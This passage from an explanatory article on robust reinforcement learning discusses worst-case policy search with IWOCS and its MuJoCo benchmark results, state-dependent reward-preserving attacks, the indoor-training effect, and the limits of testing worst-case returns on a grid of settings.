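1. Solve the MDP with p = 0. The best return is 10 after a first fast step and 9.7 after a first slow one, so the candidate policy is fast.
2. Search for the worst p for this policy, which is 0.1, and solve that MDP too. The two numbers are now 6.67 and 7.
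3. Give each action the lower of its two numbers, which are 6.67 for fast and 7 for slow. The candidate policy becomes slow.
4. Search again. No p lowers the return of slow below 7, so the method stops.

The method adds an MDP to its list only when the search finds a new bad case, and each training run uses a fixed MDP, which is easier than training against an opponent that changes during training. But the method can stop too early. Its computed values never rise from one round to the next, so they converge, but they may not converge to the robust values.

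### Benchmark results

Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on eleven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with bodies such as a hopper, a walker and a four-legged ant. They varied friction and mass in some tasks and added a third parameter in others. Each method had 4 or 5 million training steps and ten runs. They tested on a uniform grid of parameter settings, 100 with two parameters and 1,000 with three, and recorded the lowest and average return.

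The scores are scaled so that 0 is the score from ordinary training with the algorithm TD3 on the default setting, and a difference of 1 is the size of the gap between that score and M2TD3's. The table gives means over the eleven tasks.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.0 | −1.71 |
| M3DDPG (another adversarial method) | 0.15 | −1.48 |
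| Domain randomisation | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| IWOCS | 1.88 | 3.01 |
| IWOCS with a grid search | 2.04 | 3.13 |

The two older adversarial methods lowered the average return substantially and gained almost nothing in the worst case. M2TD3 improved the worst case in every task, but its average return was below that of ordinary training in three of the eleven tasks. Domain randomisation doesn't search for the worst case, but it achieved 70% of M2TD3's worst-case gain and a higher average return, which makes it a strong baseline for anyone who doesn't need a guarantee.

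IWOCS's lead is less clear than it appears from the mean scores. For the grid-search variant, two versions of the hopper task, with worst-case scores of 6.52 and 4.94, make up half of the total, and the median score is 1.18. Both variants did worse than M2TD3 on the ant. IWOCS also trains its policies with SAC, while M2TD3 and the domain randomisation baseline use TD3, so some of the gain may come from the underlying algorithm. In states unlike those in its training runs, IWOCS falls back on a policy trained by domain randomisation, which Zouitine and colleagues suggest is one reason for its high average.

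The search for bad MDPs sometimes fails. In a task where a humanoid must stand up, the first worst-case score was about 56,700 in all ten runs. Six runs raised it to between 68,800 and 74,600. The other four found the same bad setting again and stopped without improving the score.

These averages are only a rough measure of how much performance a method gives up for robustness, because they combine the default setting with all the others. A method can perform better at the edges of the grid but worse in the middle, which the designers think is probably closest to the real robot.

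### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An adversary that is too strong can stop a policy from learning anything, because if every attempt fails, the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A weak adversary avoids this, but the policy learns little from it. The right strength can also differ from place to place, since a disturbance that is harmless in an open field may be fatal on a narrow bridge.

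Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January, let the strength depend on the state. For each state and action, the best return still attainable under the attack must be at least

worst-case return + α × (nominal return − worst-case return),

where both returns are also the best attainable. At α = 1 the adversary may take nothing away, and at α = 0 it has its full strength. In a small grid world with a large uncertainty set, ordinary robust value iteration kept the agent away from the goal altogether. With α = 0.3 the agent reached it.

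On the machine, α = 0.7 requires the best attainable return from Up to be at least 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 9.1, which limits p to 0.011. Any α above 0 keeps p below 1/21, so fast always remains the better action and the operator never learns to choose slow. This kind of training can therefore preserve the nominal return by giving up the robust choice. In richer problems, the agent can still learn a safer route, but only if the route's worst-case advantage exceeds roughly α/(1 − α) times the nominal return it gives up, a factor of 2.3 at α = 0.7.

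The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Schott and colleagues took a policy trained with SAC and kept training it while an adversary shifted its sensor readings by up to 0.5 in the direction that most lowered its expected return. A network trained alongside the policy estimated the return the policy would get under each size of shift, and the adversary used these estimates to choose the size.

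Schott and colleagues then tested the policies without attacks and with attacks of many sizes, averaging over 20 episodes per test. All the policies trained this way kept a high return without attacks, and the one trained with α = 0.7 did best overall. Policies trained against shifts of one fixed size did well mainly near that size, and training against large fixed shifts made the return without attacks collapse. Training with shifts of random size gave broader protection but did worse than α = 0.7 both with attacks and without.

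This is encouraging evidence that a policy can be made robust without losing much nominal return, though it comes from one simulated body. The attacks changed only the policy's observations, not the transition probabilities, so the results don't show how the method would handle a heavier body or a slippery floor.

### When training in the test environment does worse

Comparisons between trained policies also depend on how well each policy learned. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, show that a policy trained in a different environment can outperform one trained in the test environment. They built 60 MDPs from simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout by changing the layouts, opponents' behaviour and the transition probabilities.

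They changed the probabilities by adding random noise to every entry and rescaling the results to sum to 1. They drew new noise before each game, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The noise allows moves that the rules forbid. One agent trained and played in the noisy game, while the other trained in the clean game and played in the noisy one without further training.

In several of the games, the agent from the clean game earned more. On one Pac-Man layout it did so at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. Each result averages 500 agents after 1,000 games of training, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Bono and colleagues also found the same result in some cases where a ghost's or paddle's behaviour changed, instead of random noise being added.

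The effect must come from learning, because by definition no policy can beat the noisy game's optimal policy in that game. Noise makes it harder to find out which actions are good, and 1,000 games were apparently too few to overcome this. When the two agents had explored much the same states and actions, the one trained in the clean game did at least as well. When that agent had left important states unexplored, the one trained with noise did better, a milder case of the information deficit.

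Bono and colleagues measured mean reward, so their study doesn't directly test worst-case performance, but it gives reason for caution about benchmarks of robust training. A robust method may look worse than ordinary training because it is harder to train, even when its objective is the right one, and a longer run might reverse the ranking.

### What a grid of test settings misses

The worst-case scores in the MuJoCo benchmark are the lowest returns on a grid of 100 or 1,000 settings. Other settings in the range could give lower returns, so apart from noise, each score is an upper limit on the worst-case return, while a guarantee needs a lower limit.

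The gap between the worst case found in a test and the true worst case can be large when the return doesn't simply fall as a parameter rises. The two-state process that earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state has returns of 9 and 10 at the two ends of its range, but its lowest return, 4.99, is near the middle. Testing only the ends would therefore give a worst case of 9.

A finer grid helps if one can limit how fast the return changes between neighbouring settings. With ten evenly spaced values of p from 0 to 0.1, every p is within 0.0056 of a tested one. Lobel and Parr's bound then limits the drop in return that the tests could miss to 0.48 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 35.5 out of a possible 100, which is too loose for most purposes. For a deterministic physics simulator, total variation distance gives no useful limit. A bound based on Wasserstein distance requires the value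 function to be smooth, which usually can't be guaranteed when a neural network controls a robot that may fall over.

A grid of test settings grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 settings, and ten give ten billion. Each setting needs several episodes because one episode gives a noisy estimate of the return. The minimum of many noisy estimates also tends to be lower than the true worst-case return. If a policy had exactly the same return in 100 settings, the lowest of the 100 estimates would on average be about 2.5 standard errors below that return.

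Testers who use an optimiser to search for the worst setting face the same problem as IWOCS, since a search that finds nothing worse may have failed. Testing on randomly drawn settings gives a more reliable but weaker guarantee. If a policy's return is above some threshold in every one of 100 independently drawn settings, and noise in the estimates is negligible, the testers can be 95% confident that it falls below the threshold in at most 3% of settings, weighted by the distribution they drew from. This percentile guarantee doesn't cover the worst setting, which may be among that 3%.
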